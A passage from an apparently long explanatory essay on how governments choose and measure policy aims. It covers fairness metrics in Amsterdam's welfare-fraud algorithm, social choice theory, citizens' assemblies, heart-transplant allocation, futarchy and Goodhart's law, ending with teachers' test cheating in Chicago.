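| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| FPR | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

Even the measures that show the same group was worse off give different sizes for the gap. The false positive share was 29% higher for non-Dutch applicants, and the false positive rate was 70% higher.

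The city's standard also protects innocent people less than it seems to. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data deserved an investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch false positive share to the Dutch level of 13.7%, innocent non-Dutch applicants would still have had a 34% chance of being wrongly flagged, compared with 26% for innocent Dutch applicants. An innocent applicant might reasonably care more about that chance than about the burden on the group. The 60% and 47% are uncertain because, as the city admitted, its staff had to use their own judgement about who deserved investigation.

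To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants who had deserved investigation and more to those who had not, and did the opposite for Western applicants. This made the two groups' false positive shares almost equal. But the gap between the groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. Full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and that disparity also widened.

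In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and its bias reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It was also more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a group the city had not checked. With so few applications, some of these differences could be due to chance. The model also failed at its main purpose, since it led to more investigations and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. It may have flagged so many because more than half of the cases in its training data deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people.

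Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consultancy Deloitte. It went back to relying on caseworkers, although in its own tests they had been more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told Guo and Geiger that going back to caseworkers was also a decision. That decision would have been easier to defend if the city had also set out to correct the caseworkers' bias.

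### Whether unequal error rates are unfair

The philosopher Brian Hedden thinks that most of these measures were never requirements of fairness, so a government that violates them need not have done anything unfair. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021), people receive weighted coins, each labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and go at random into one of two rooms. A predictor reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. Suppose the coins land exactly as often as their labels suggest:

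| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 75%, 8 labelled 12.5% | 10 labelled 60%, 10 labelled 40% |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| FPR | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| FNR | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| PPV | 9/12 = 75% | 6/10 = 60% |

The base rates are equal, but every measure of error differs between the rooms. The predictor ignores the rooms and uses the best available information, so it seems perfectly fair. It makes more mistakes in room B only because the coins there are harder to predict. Hedden considers eleven measures and concludes that none is necessary for fairness, except perhaps calibration.

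Hedden accepts that race is not like a room, since it affects people's lives and therefore the facts on which a prediction relies. Hertweck also objects to comparing people with coins in *People are not coins* (2023), which summarizes a reply by Eleonora Viganò, Hertweck and two colleagues. The label on a coin describes that coin, but a welfare model scores applicants by how *other* people with similar records behaved. An innocent applicant with a high score bears the consequences of what those people did, which is a reason to care how often this happens in each group.

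Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm. If only actual cheating justifies an investigation, all innocent people should face the same chance of one, so false positive rates should be equal across groups. If a high risk on the available evidence is enough, people with the same risk should face the same chance, whatever their group. Choosing between these views of what justifies an investigation is a value judgement.

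Hedden's example shows that a gap in error rates doesn't prove a prediction is unfair. But a city also has to decide what to do with its predictions, and Hedden allows that those decisions can be unfair even when the predictions are not. Hedden suggests that the best remedy may then be to change something other than the algorithm, such as taxes, the justice system or the level of risk at which officials act.

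### Judging by consequences

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that officials should usually estimate each person's risk as accurately as they can and then apply the same threshold to everyone. Equalising error rates can mean treating people with the same risk differently. Suppose everyone the model flags in Eastside and Westside has a 60% risk of having cheated, and everyone else has a 40% risk in Eastside and a 10% risk in Westside. To lower Eastside's false positive rate from 40% to 10%, the city would have to leave alone 375 people with a 60% risk but investigate everyone in Westside with the same risk. To raise Westside's rate to 40%, it would have to flag about 267 people with a 10% risk, of whom 240 would be innocent.

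Officials who use a single threshold still have to decide where to set it. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as wrongly labelling someone high-risk. If a missed case is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, officials should act when the risk is above 1/(1 + k), which is about 28% when *k* is 2.6 and about 6% when it is 15. In the fraud example, a 28% threshold would mean investigating everybody in Eastside and 200 people in Westside, and a 6% threshold would mean investigating everybody in both. The threshold for calling a city's water safe also depended on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm.

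Scores that are accurate on average are not enough to ensure fairness either. A city that scored people only by district would give everyone in Eastside 50% and everyone in Westside 20%. These scores would be perfectly calibrated but would ignore everything that distinguishes an honest Eastsider from a dishonest one. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, the illegal practice in which American banks refused loans to creditworthy people because of where they lived.

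Five years later, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in a longer paper also called *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, made a more general case for choosing policies by their consequences. Their main example is a college that wants students who are both well prepared and diverse. They prove that under any of several popular fairness rules, the college would almost always admit a class that is less prepared and less diverse than one it could have admitted without the rule. If so, the rule harms some of the people it is meant to protect. The proof doesn't determine how much preparation the college should give up for more diversity, so the college must still decide that.

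Kasy, the economist who set out the framework of objective functions, argues in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* (2024) that most definitions of fairness reflect the interests of decision-makers, such as profit. Kasy wants researchers to study instead how automated decisions affect the distribution of welfare. In Amsterdam, researchers would have needed to find out how a needless investigation affects a family and compare that with what the money saved could do for others. This approach is a better guide to policy than a table of error rates, but it treats fairness as part of the objective function. Someone who thinks that innocent people have a right to equal protection from wrongful investigation would treat equal false positive rates as a constraint, and would keep it even if dropping it raised the value of the objective function.

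### Settling for nearly equal

Officials may not need exact equality. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) used mathematical analysis and experiments on five real datasets to show that many models can come close to equality on all three measures, even when base rates differ moderately. For example, if the base rates in two districts are 25% and 20%, a model with a positive predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% in both has false positive rates of 13.3% and 10%. A city that tolerates a gap of five percentage points would accept that model.

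Kleinberg and colleagues proved that the three conditions can be *almost* met only if base rates are almost equal or prediction is almost perfect. This is compatible with Bell and colleagues' results, because "almost" can cover differences that matter little in practice. For Eastside and Westside, whose base rates are 30 points apart, the original model would not meet the conditions even with a tolerance of five points on each measure.

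Bell and colleagues also found that the measures are often easier to reconcile when officials can select only a few people, perhaps partly because the error rates get smaller. Suppose the city can catch only 10% of the cheats in each district, with the PPV still at 60%. The false positive rates fall to 6.7% in Eastside and 1.7% in Westside, a gap of five percentage points. But an innocent person in Eastside is still four times as likely to be investigated as one in Westside. Whether the city has nearly achieved fairness depends on whether it should compare the rates by their difference or their ratio, a choice statisticians also face when they measure inequality.

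Bell and colleagues mention tolerances of 2%, 5% and 10%, and say the right one depends on how officials will use the model. A five-point gap may be tolerable when a flag leads to a phone call but not when it leads to jail. Corbett-Davies and colleagues would still object, because they think approximate equality has much the same faults as exact equality. In *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, Beigang (2023) argues that equal predictive values and equal error rates are always compatible if their definitions are suitably changed. People who cared about the original measures would then have to decide whether the new ones still capture what mattered to them.

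### Whether to predict at all

All of these proposals assume that officials should make predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative complaints, about how a person fares relative to others, from non-comparative ones. Someone who objects to being scored by an algorithm at all has a non-comparative complaint, and equalizing error rates does not address it.

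Amsterdam's Participation Council, a group of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others who advise the city, made an objection of this kind to Smart Check. After city staff presented the model in autumn 2021, the council's comments led them to use fewer variables and leave out age. In March 2022 the council still told the city to stop the experiment because it affected citizens' fundamental rights. It also called the model "disproportionate", since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. If a model caught 60% of the fraud in 1,000 such applications and wrongly flagged 10% of the honest ones, it would flag 18 fraudulent applications and 97 honest ones. The city could reply that it was looking for serious errors of every kind, not only fraud, and that caseworkers were already sending people to investigators. But data on how common serious errors are would not settle how many honest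 people the city may investigate to find one.

The city could instead choose people at random, which would give every innocent person the same chance of being investigated. In Eastside and Westside, the model flags 700 people, of whom 420 are cheats. If the city chose 700 of the 2,000 claimants at random, it would expect to find only 245 cheats and to investigate 455 innocent people instead of 280. The false positive rate would be 35% in both districts. Innocent people in Eastside would be slightly better off than under the model, and those in Westside much worse off. Someone who cares about the total number of needless investigations would prefer the model, while someone who thinks no one should be singled out because of how similar people behaved might accept more of them.

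Another option is to use prediction for a different purpose. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised Amsterdam, thought that no technical correction could make Smart Check acceptable. He asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. Such a model would also make mistakes, and these might also affect some groups more than others, but someone wrongly identified might receive nothing worse than an unnecessary letter.

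Amsterdam's elected city council had little chance to debate any of this, because its members learned about Smart Check only in March 2023, after officials had spent years on it and had already chosen the standard of fairness. Council member Elisabeth IJmker told Guo and Geiger that questions such as "What is bias?" are "where politics comes in, or ethics".

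## Who should choose the aim, and by what procedure

If choosing a standard of fairness is a matter for politics, a government might hope to settle it by asking the public, since what people want is a fact that researchers can measure. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, tried this for one number that governments need: how much more a gain in wellbeing matters when it goes to someone less satisfied with life.

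They surveyed a representative sample of 2,068 British adults in August 2025. People rated their own lives from 0 to 10 and saw how the rest of the country had answered. They then said how valuable it is to raise somebody by one point from each level. The researchers fixed the value of a rise from 2 to 3 at 100 and let people value each higher step anywhere from 0 to 100. These were the median answers:

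| Step | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 | 5 to 6 | 6 to 7 | 7 to 8 | 8 to 9 | 9 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 100 | 83 | 80 | 72 | 69 | 60 | 50 | 49 |

The researchers fitted the isoelastic function to the answers, using life satisfaction in place of income, and estimated inequality aversion at 0.48. At that value, a one-point gain for someone at 2 counts about twice as much as one for someone at 8, which is enough to change decisions. In their example, one policy raises 1,000 people from 2 to 3, and another with the same cost raises 1,500 people from 8 to 9. The second adds more points, but the first has the higher total under the public's weights, 100,000 to 75,000.

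Layard and Oparina call the choice of weights "an ethical question, to which there is no scientific answer", and offer their results as a guide to what the public thinks. A government that wanted to adopt 0.48 would still have to decide which question to ask, whose answers to use and how to combine them, and explain why the result should bind anyone.

The level of inequality aversion depends heavily on whose answers are counted. About 21% of people said the questions made no sense to them, and they tended to give every step the same value, so their inequality aversion was close to zero (−0.10). Among the 27% who said the questions made complete sense, it was 0.61. Excluding people who were confused would raise the overall figure, but it would also give graduates more influence, because people with less education found the task less clear. Inequality aversion also varied with how people rated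 their own lives, from 0.57 among those at 3 or 4 to 0.14 among those at 10. The first policy in the example is better only if inequality aversion is above about 0.29, so people who rated their lives at 10 would choose the second.

The wording of the question matters even more. Cooper and colleagues offered 300 British adults gambles between levels of life satisfaction. If a rise from 2 to 4 is worth 100, a rise from 8 to 10 is worth between 2 and 13 according to their results, but more than 50 according to Layard and Oparina's. Studies of income show a similar split. Inequality aversion is usually between 0.1 and 0.5 when researchers ask about taking money from a richer person to give some of it to a poorer one, and from 1 to 3 or more when they ask people to choose between whole societies. Nobody knows which of these questions measures people's actual views, if people hold a single view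 at all.

The average can also be a median or a mean. Layard and Oparina prefer the median, which gives 0.48, partly because of the idea that the median voter should decide. The mean gives 0.62. If the second policy helped 2,100 people instead of 1,500, it would win using the median but lose using the mean.

Finally, the government needs a reason to do what the typical person wants. Most Britons supported the death penalty when Parliament suspended it for murder in 1965, and many people now think Parliament was right to ignore them. Anyone who agrees, but wants public opinion to settle how much inequality matters, needs to explain why it shouldn't also settle whether to hang murderers. Manski (2025) points out in *What is the General Welfare?* that people may also disagree about how to combine their preferences. Researchers could survey them about that too, but then somebody would have to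 decide how to combine those answers.

The survey is still useful. Analysts who use life satisfaction usually give every point equal weight, and it should bother them that the typical person doesn't.

### Why preferences may not add up

Suppose a council simply wants to follow its voters. It can build a library, a park or a swimming pool, and it has three voters:

- Asha prefers the library to the park and the park to the pool.
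- Ben prefers the park to the pool and the pool to the library.
- Cara prefers the pool to the library and the library to the park.

Suppose a three-member council must choose between building a library, a park and a pool. Two members prefer the library to the park, two prefer the park to the pool, and two prefer the pool to the library. Whatever the council builds, a majority would rather have something else. If it votes on two options and then votes between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the result.

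The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty is not peculiar to majority voting. Arrow considered every possible rule for turning individual rankings of three or more options into one ranking for society, and set four conditions:

- The rule produces a complete and consistent ranking, whatever the voters' rankings are.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, society's ranking puts it higher.
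- How society ranks two options depends only on how the voters rank those two.
- No single voter's preferences always prevail.

No rule meets all four conditions. Majority voting fails the first, as the example shows. Another common method, which gives two points for each first place and one for each second, fails the third. Suppose three voters rank the library first, the park second and the pool last, while two rank the park first, the pool second and the library last. The park wins with seven points to the library's six. If the council drops the pool and gives one point for a first place, the library wins by three to two, even though no voter has changed their mind about the library or the park.

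Amartya Sen argued, most fully in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), that Arrow's result depends on how little the rule is allowed to know. A ranking doesn't show how much people would gain or how badly off they are. Suppose the council also knows how well each voter's life would go, on a scale that means the same for everyone:

| | Asha | Ben | Cara | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
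| Library | 9 | 2 | 5 | 16 | 2 |
| Park | 8 | 9 | 4 | 21 | 4 |
| Pool | 6 | 6 | 7 | 19 | 6 |

The voters' rankings are the same as before, but the cycle has gone. A council that wants the highest total will build the park, and one that cares most about the worst-off person will build the pool. Sen also showed that rough comparisons can be enough. The library would have a higher total than the pool only if Asha's points were worth more than twice as much as everyone else's, so a council that is sure they aren't worth that much can rule out the library.

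This is a good answer to Arrow, but it relies on value judgements. Somebody has to decide what counts as wellbeing, how to compare one person's with another's, and whether to maximise the total or the wellbeing of the worst-off person. As Manski recounts, economists who tried to avoid such comparisons could endorse only changes that harm nobody, and most real policies harm somebody. Manski also complains that economists tend to assume a social welfare function instead of finding out what people value, and that some pick one that supports the policies they already favour.

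### Politicians, experts and citizens' assemblies

Most democracies leave the choice of aims to elected politicians, who have to defend their choices in public, can be voted out, and can weigh one aim against another across a whole budget. But politicians can learn little from an election about what voters think of any particular aim. Suppose five voters care equally about three issues. Three of them agree with the Red party on two issues and with the Blue party on the third, which is a different issue for each of them. The other two agree with Blue on everything. If they all vote for the party they agree with on more issues, Red wins by three votes to two, although on each issue three of the five prefer Blue's position. Legislatures also pass vague laws because vague aims are easier to agree on, and officials then have to choose the numbers. Children, foreigners and future generations have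 no vote.

Expert panels can be more consistent than politicians and know more about the consequences of each aim, but they have no special knowledge of how much equality is worth. Thoma imagines a social scientist who builds a measure of national wellbeing from her own moral intuitions. Ministers then maximise it while telling the public that they are following the science. Heather Douglas thinks experts should have to account for their value judgements, either to the politicians who appoint them or in published reports. Thoma replies that publishing the reasons achieves little if people who reject them can't do anything about it. The philosopher Philip Kitcher wants science to reflect the values that citizens would settle on after an ideal discussion informed by scientists. But nobody can be sure what those values would be, and citizens don't get a say if the discussion is only imagined.

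A citizens' assembly is an attempt to have members of the public discuss what a policy should aim at. Organisers choose people by lottery, usually so that the group matches the population in age, sex and region. The members hear from experts and campaigners, debate for several weekends and vote on recommendations. They have more time to think than ordinary voters do and, unlike politicians, they don't face re-election. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens, set up by politicians who were wary of the subject, voted by 64% to allow abortion whatever the reason. In a referendum the next year, 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban.

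However, people who agree to spend their weekends at an assembly may differ from those who decline, and the organisers choose the question and the speakers. An assembly also has only the power that politicians give it. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 2019–20 climate convention "without filter", but the government later dropped or weakened many of them. Assemblies seem most useful where the parties are stuck or afraid of an issue, as they were in Ireland. For numbers such as a discount rate, it is probably best for experts to explain what each choice implies and for politicians to choose and answer for it.

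### School start times in Boston

Even a body with clear authority can approve an aim without knowing what that aim will require. Boston's schools share a fleet of buses, so they must start at different times. In 2017 the school district had researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compute a better timetable. The city's school committee wanted later starts for teenagers, who tend to sleep too little, and earlier finishes for young children. The researchers' plan would have cut the share of high-school students starting before 8 a.m. from 74% to 6%.

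The plan would also have changed the hours of most schools, and many younger children would have had to start at 7.15. Parents had arranged work and childcare around the old hours, and they protested as soon as the district published the new ones in December. The district dropped the plan within weeks.

The computer's timetable met the stated aims, but those aims gave too little weight to disruption and to what a very early start means for a family. Many people discovered how much they cared about these things only when they saw their own school's new hours, as Dewey would have expected. But the protest was not a fair measure of public opinion. People who stand to lose something they have are more likely to protest than people who might gain, and working parents with little free time may not turn up at all. The district could have published several timetables, with the number of families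 each would help and inconvenience, before asking the committee to commit to its aims.

### Who gets a donated heart

More than 100,000 people in the United States are waiting for an organ. The country's transplant network has begun to rank those who need lungs by a weighted sum of factors such as medical urgency, expected benefit and distance from the donor. It is considering the same system for hearts.

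The weights come partly from a public exercise that anyone can join. Participants see two factors at a time, such as blood type and distance, and say which matters more if all else is equal. In the standard version of the method, they also say how much more. Suppose someone considers urgency twice as important as expected benefit and six times as important as distance. The weights are then 60%, 30% and 10%. A patient who scores 80 for urgency, 50 for benefit and 20 for distance gets 65 points, and one who scores 50, 90 and 90 gets 66. If urgency had a weight of 65% and benefit 25%, the first patient would get the organ instead.

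An exercise that is open to everyone is transparent, but its participants are self-selected. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, add that participants judge means instead of ends. Few people know how a higher weight on distance would change the number of lives saved. The researchers therefore showed people pairs of overall results for the whole country, such as one with more years of life gained and another with more transplants for disadvantaged patients. After a person had made about 40 choices, an algorithm could estimate how much that person cared about each of six outcomes.

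On average, people gave a weight of 37% to years of life gained, 28% to survival on the waiting list and 12% to the share of patients who receive a transplant within a year. Transplants for patients who are hard to match biologically got 10%, those for patients from poor areas 9%, and short journeys for the organ 4%. But only 26 people took part, all recruited through academic communities, so the researchers' term "human values" overstates how representative the result is. Participants also disagreed in ways the average doesn't show. The weights for hard-to-match patients had a standard deviation of 16 points, more than their average, which means that a few people cared about this far more than the rest. Zilberstein and colleagues acknowledge that taking the mean is one of many ways to combine the answers.

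They then used the average weights to design a new policy, and tested it in a simulation of nine months of 2019. The table compares it with the current policy and with one that always gives the heart to the patient who would gain the most years:

| Outcome | Current policy | Most years gained | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
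| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, patients from poor areas | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Transplant rate, patients who are hard to match | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Miles travelled per donor heart | 610 | 745 | 731 |

The new policy does better than the current one on everything except distance. Anyone who cares little about distance should therefore prefer it, whatever their other weights, so the small and unusual sample hardly matters for that comparison. The sample matters more when the new policy is compared with the one that gains the most years, because the new policy gives up about 0.1 years per donor and 0.3 points on the overall transplant rate to help more disadvantaged patients. More people than the 26 sampled should decide whether that is worth it.

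### Reading values off past policy

Another way to find a society's values is to look at what its government already does. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, tried this with PROGRESA, a Mexican programme launched in 1997 that gave cash to poor households. PROGRESA ranked households by a poverty score, but the score's designers never said exactly whose gains they valued more.

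The method has two steps. Because the programme reached some of its 506 villages earlier than others, at random, researchers can estimate how much each kind of household gained in consumption, children's health and school attendance. They then look for the values that would best explain the ranking, assuming that the worth of helping a household is

w × (b₁ × gain₁ + b₂ × gain₂ + b₃ × gain₃ + a)

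Here w is the household's welfare weight, each b is the value placed on one kind of gain, and a is the value of giving the money regardless of its effects. Suppose a programme ranks farmers ahead of shopkeepers, and only consumption matters. If a farmer would gain 150 pesos and a shopkeeper 100, the ranking is consistent with equal weights, or even with a farmer's weight as low as two-thirds of a shopkeeper's. If the farmer would gain only 50 pesos and the shopkeeper still 100, the ranking implies that the farmer's weight is at least twice the shopkeeper's.

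Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), in *The hidden values in government policy decisions*, explain that PROGRESA gave indigenous households no extra weight, and perhaps slightly less than others. It ranked them about 60% higher than other households, but they also gained much more from the money. The programme favoured poorer households, larger households and those whose head had little education. It also put more weight on consumption than the households themselves did. In a 2023 survey, people living in Mexico mostly shared these priorities, except that they wanted to favour indigenous households.

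The method needs a good estimate of who gains how much, and somebody has to decide which characteristics may affect a household's weight. If officials ranked some households by mistake or to please a local politician, the method may treat that ranking as a reflection of their values. A more basic objection is that the values behind a past policy may have been bad. A study of South African budgets under apartheid would have found a very low weight on black children's education, but that finding would not have justified keeping the weight low. The method is still valuable as an audit. An official who learns that a scoring rule implies a weight nobody would defend has a strong reason to change the rule, and Björkegren and colleagues note that campaigners can run such an audit without the government's permission.

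### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson wants to separate values from facts by law. In the system he describes in *Futarchy*, elected representatives would define a numerical measure of national welfare, and betting markets would decide which policies raise it. In an essay for the Cato Institute, he suggests that legislatures start with future national income and later add things such as leisure, happiness and artistic achievement.

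Suppose the welfare measure runs from 0 to 100, and a contract pays £1 for each point it reaches in ten years. When somebody proposes a new tax, two markets open for the contract. Bets in the first stand only if the tax passes, and bets in the second only if it fails. If the contract sells for £54 in the first market and £52 in the second, traders expect the tax to raise welfare by two points, and the tax becomes law.

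Hanson argues that markets reward people who know something and drive out those who don't. Betting odds have predicted American elections better than polls, and markets have predicted Hewlett-Packard's printer sales better than the company's own forecasts. His proposed system would also be neutral between left and right, since it could produce socialism or a minimal state, depending on what voters want and which policies traders think will achieve it.

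The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that the prices don't show what a policy would cause. If a government will build a railway only when the economy booms, traders will price in higher welfare with the railway than without it, even if the railway does no good. Dynomight also gives an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and otherwise always lands tails. People bet on each coin landing heads. B's type is then revealed, the coin with the higher price is flipped, and bets on the other are cancelled. Bets on B will usually stand only if it always lands heads, so traders will pay far more than 59 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if B lands heads. Someone who looked at the prices before B's type was revealed would wrongly think B the better choice.

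In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices go wrong in such cases, but he says this happens only because new information arrives between the price and the decision. Governments could avoid this by announcing when they will decide, letting insiders trade, and deciding as soon as the market closes. This seems right in principle, though governments rarely keep to a timetable when news breaks.

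Even if the markets worked perfectly, the legislature would still have the hardest job, which is to put a number on every trade-off in advance. Hanson's *Ways to Choose A Futarchy Welfare Measure* considers having the legislature vote on edits to an existing formula. It also considers a more radical option, in which people could sell their citizenship and the measure would be the market value of all citizenships and property. That would avoid the argument over weights, but only by weighting people according to what they, or whoever wants their place, can pay. The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that values and beliefs can be separated so easily. The experience of the parents in Boston supports his doubt, because they learned what they valued by seeing a particular plan. A legislature could revise its formula after such a surprise, but by then the policy might already be law.

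### Several indicators instead of one

All these procedures are meant to produce a single set of values. Thoma argues that a single official measure would be bad for democracy even if the public had chosen it fairly. In her example, a family is choosing a holiday destination. One child cares only about swimming and boats, and the child's brothers care only about ice cream. The parents hand out a dossier with detailed information about ice-cream shops but nothing about water. The child complains, so the family votes on its priorities, and ice cream wins. The dossier now matches the family's democratic choice, but the child still can't tell which places have a beach. The child therefore can't argue for one of them or point out that a town with excellent ice cream also has a lake.

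If the government measures only what the winners of a vote care about, people whose values lost must accept the decision without the data they would need to challenge it later or find out how it harmed them. Once officials have used a measure for years, they tend to keep using it even when public opinion changes.

Thoma recommends two remedies. One is a dashboard, which reports several measures without combining them. New Zealand's covers 12 areas of life, including health, housing and cultural identity. The other is an index with adjustable weights. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development publishes one that compares countries on 11 aspects of life and lets users decide how much each counts. Britain's statistics office similarly lets people calculate an inflation rate for their own household.

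Somebody still has to choose which measures go on the dashboard and decide what to do, and a minister can boast about whichever measure has gone up. But a dashboard makes it harder for ministers to present a choice between values as a scientific result, because anyone can see which measures got worse. Thoma's argument is strongest for broad measures such as national wellbeing, on which people will always disagree. A small group with a shared purpose may well be able to agree on one measure. Anna Alexandrova and Mark Fabian worked with a British anti-poverty charity to define "thriving" for the charity's own purposes.

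### Deciding without agreeing on the weights

People who disagree about values can often act without settling the disagreement. They can rank the options under every set of weights that any of them considers reasonable, and argue only where the rankings differ.

Suppose a city can afford one of four projects. Its councillors have three aims and can't agree on how much each should count, but they all accept that each should get at least 20% of the weight. No aim can then get more than 60%. The table shows how well each project serves each aim, out of 100, and its overall score when one aim gets 60% and the others 20%:

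| Project | Total gain | Gain to the poorest | Environment | Score if total gain gets 60% | Score if the poorest get 60% | Score if environment gets 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 80 | 70 | 40 | 70 | 66 | 54 |
| Buses | 50 | 60 | 90 | 60 | 64 | 76 |
| Road | 90 | 10 | 10 | 58 | 26 | 26 |
| Museum | 40 | 50 | 30 | 40 | 44 | 36 |

Checking these three extreme cases is enough because every set of weights the councillors accept is a mixture of them. The overall score is a weighted sum, so a project that beats another in all three cases also beats it under any mixture. The clinic and the buses both beat the road and the museum in every case. The council can therefore drop the road, even though it has the largest total gain, without having to decide whether it is better than the museum.

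That leaves the clinic and the buses. If total gain and gain to the poorest count equally, the buses win when the environment gets more than about 29% of the weight. The councillors now have much less to argue about, and they know which facts to check. If a new study lowered the buses' environmental score from 90 to 50, the clinic would win in all three cases, which would settle their disagreement.

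If they still can't agree, they could use minimax regret, the rule that Manski favours for uncertain facts. The clinic scores 22 points less than the buses if the environment matters most, while the buses score at worst 10 points less than the clinic, if total gain matters most. Under this rule they would therefore choose the buses. A councillor who is confident that the environment should have a low weight has no reason to accept this, except as a fair way to end the dispute.

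The method still requires a value judgement about which weights are reasonable, though people may find it easier to agree on a range than on a number. A wide range may rule out almost none of the options. Someone who regards an aim as a constraint won't accept a weighted sum at all.

Getting the same result under different weights also can't make up for bad data. In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) simulated an invented economy in which a central planner outperformed markets under every set of weights tried. But Fernández Salguero warns that the design favoured the planner. In one typical run, about 41% of industries had no firms to supply the market, and the program fixed the planner's violations of people's rights at zero. Trying more weights could not have revealed these problems, because they were in the scores being weighted.

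## Turning the aim into a number that officials are held to

A council that has chosen the clinic or the buses still has to tell its staff what to achieve, and later check whether they did. It can rarely measure the aim itself, so it picks a proxy, such as the number of patients treated, and often sets a target for it. But once people's jobs or budgets depend on that number, they change their behavior to improve it, and it may stop being a good measure of the aim.

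### How a proxy comes apart from its aim

The economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, made the best-known statement of the problem in 1975. Governments had noticed that the amount of money in the economy rose and fell with prices, and hoped to control inflation by controlling that amount. Goodhart warned that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it for control purposes" (quoted in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood, 2006). The old pattern had formed when banks and borrowers had no reason to care about the official figure. When the government restricted the kinds of lending that counted towards it, they switched to other kinds.

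People often state Goodhart's law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her version is stronger than what Goodhart wrote, and the record of English hospitals suggests that it is too strong.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social statistics at about the same time. The more a government relies on an indicator to make decisions, he wrote, the more people will be tempted to falsify it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He thought President Nixon's crackdown on crime had mainly led police to record fewer crimes and class serious ones as minor. He also thought test scores were a useful sign of what pupils had learned under normal teaching, but not once teachers made the scores their goal.

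In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed how the work can get worse even if the measure is accurate and nobody cheats. Suppose a teacher has ten hours a week to divide between reading practice, which a test measures, and the untested rest of a good education. If *m* is the hours of measured work and *u* the hours of unmeasured work, the value to pupils is √m + √u. The square roots mean that the first hours of either achieve more than later ones.

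| | Measured hours | Unmeasured hours | Test result (√m) | Value to pupils (√m + √u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary | 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| Pay depends on the test | 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The test result rises by 41% while the value to pupils falls by 29%. An official who sees only the test result will report success. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when employers can't measure an important part of a job, they may do better to pay a fixed salary than to reward the part they can measure.

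This depends on how people would work without the reward. The table's figure for a fixed salary holds only if the teacher works all ten hours and divides them well, as someone who cares about the pupils might. If the same teacher would work only four hours, two on each kind of work, the value to pupils would be 2.83, and paying by test results would be better despite the distortion. At five hours, also split evenly, the two schemes would be equally good. So before setting a target, a government needs evidence about how well people do the job without one.

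### Test scores in Chicago

In 1996 Chicago's public school district began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading. If a school did not improve, the district could close it and dismiss or reassign the staff. The district soon also began to hold back pupils in certain grades whose scores were too low.

In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) searched the city's test records for signs that teachers or administrators had cheated, for instance by altering answer sheets. They looked for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and in which many pupils had given the same unlikely answers. They estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4–5% of classrooms each year.

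To let Jacob and Levitt check their findings, the district retested more than 100 classes in 2002, a few weeks after the official test, under conditions that made cheating impossible. In the classes they most suspected, reading scores had risen by 28.8 points in a year on the official test, twice the city's average gain, but by only 12.6 points on the retest. Classes with large gains but no suspicious answers did as well on the retest as on the official test.

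Cheating rose after 1996 in classes with weak pupils but not in average or strong ones, which were in little danger from the new rules. For a class well below average, probation raised the chance of cheating on a given test by about 0.4 percentage points, and the rule on holding pupils back raised it by about 0.65. Those increases are large, since only 1.1% of classes cheated on a typical test. They are also surprising, because the district did not close and restaff any elementary school on probation during those years.

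### Waiting times in England

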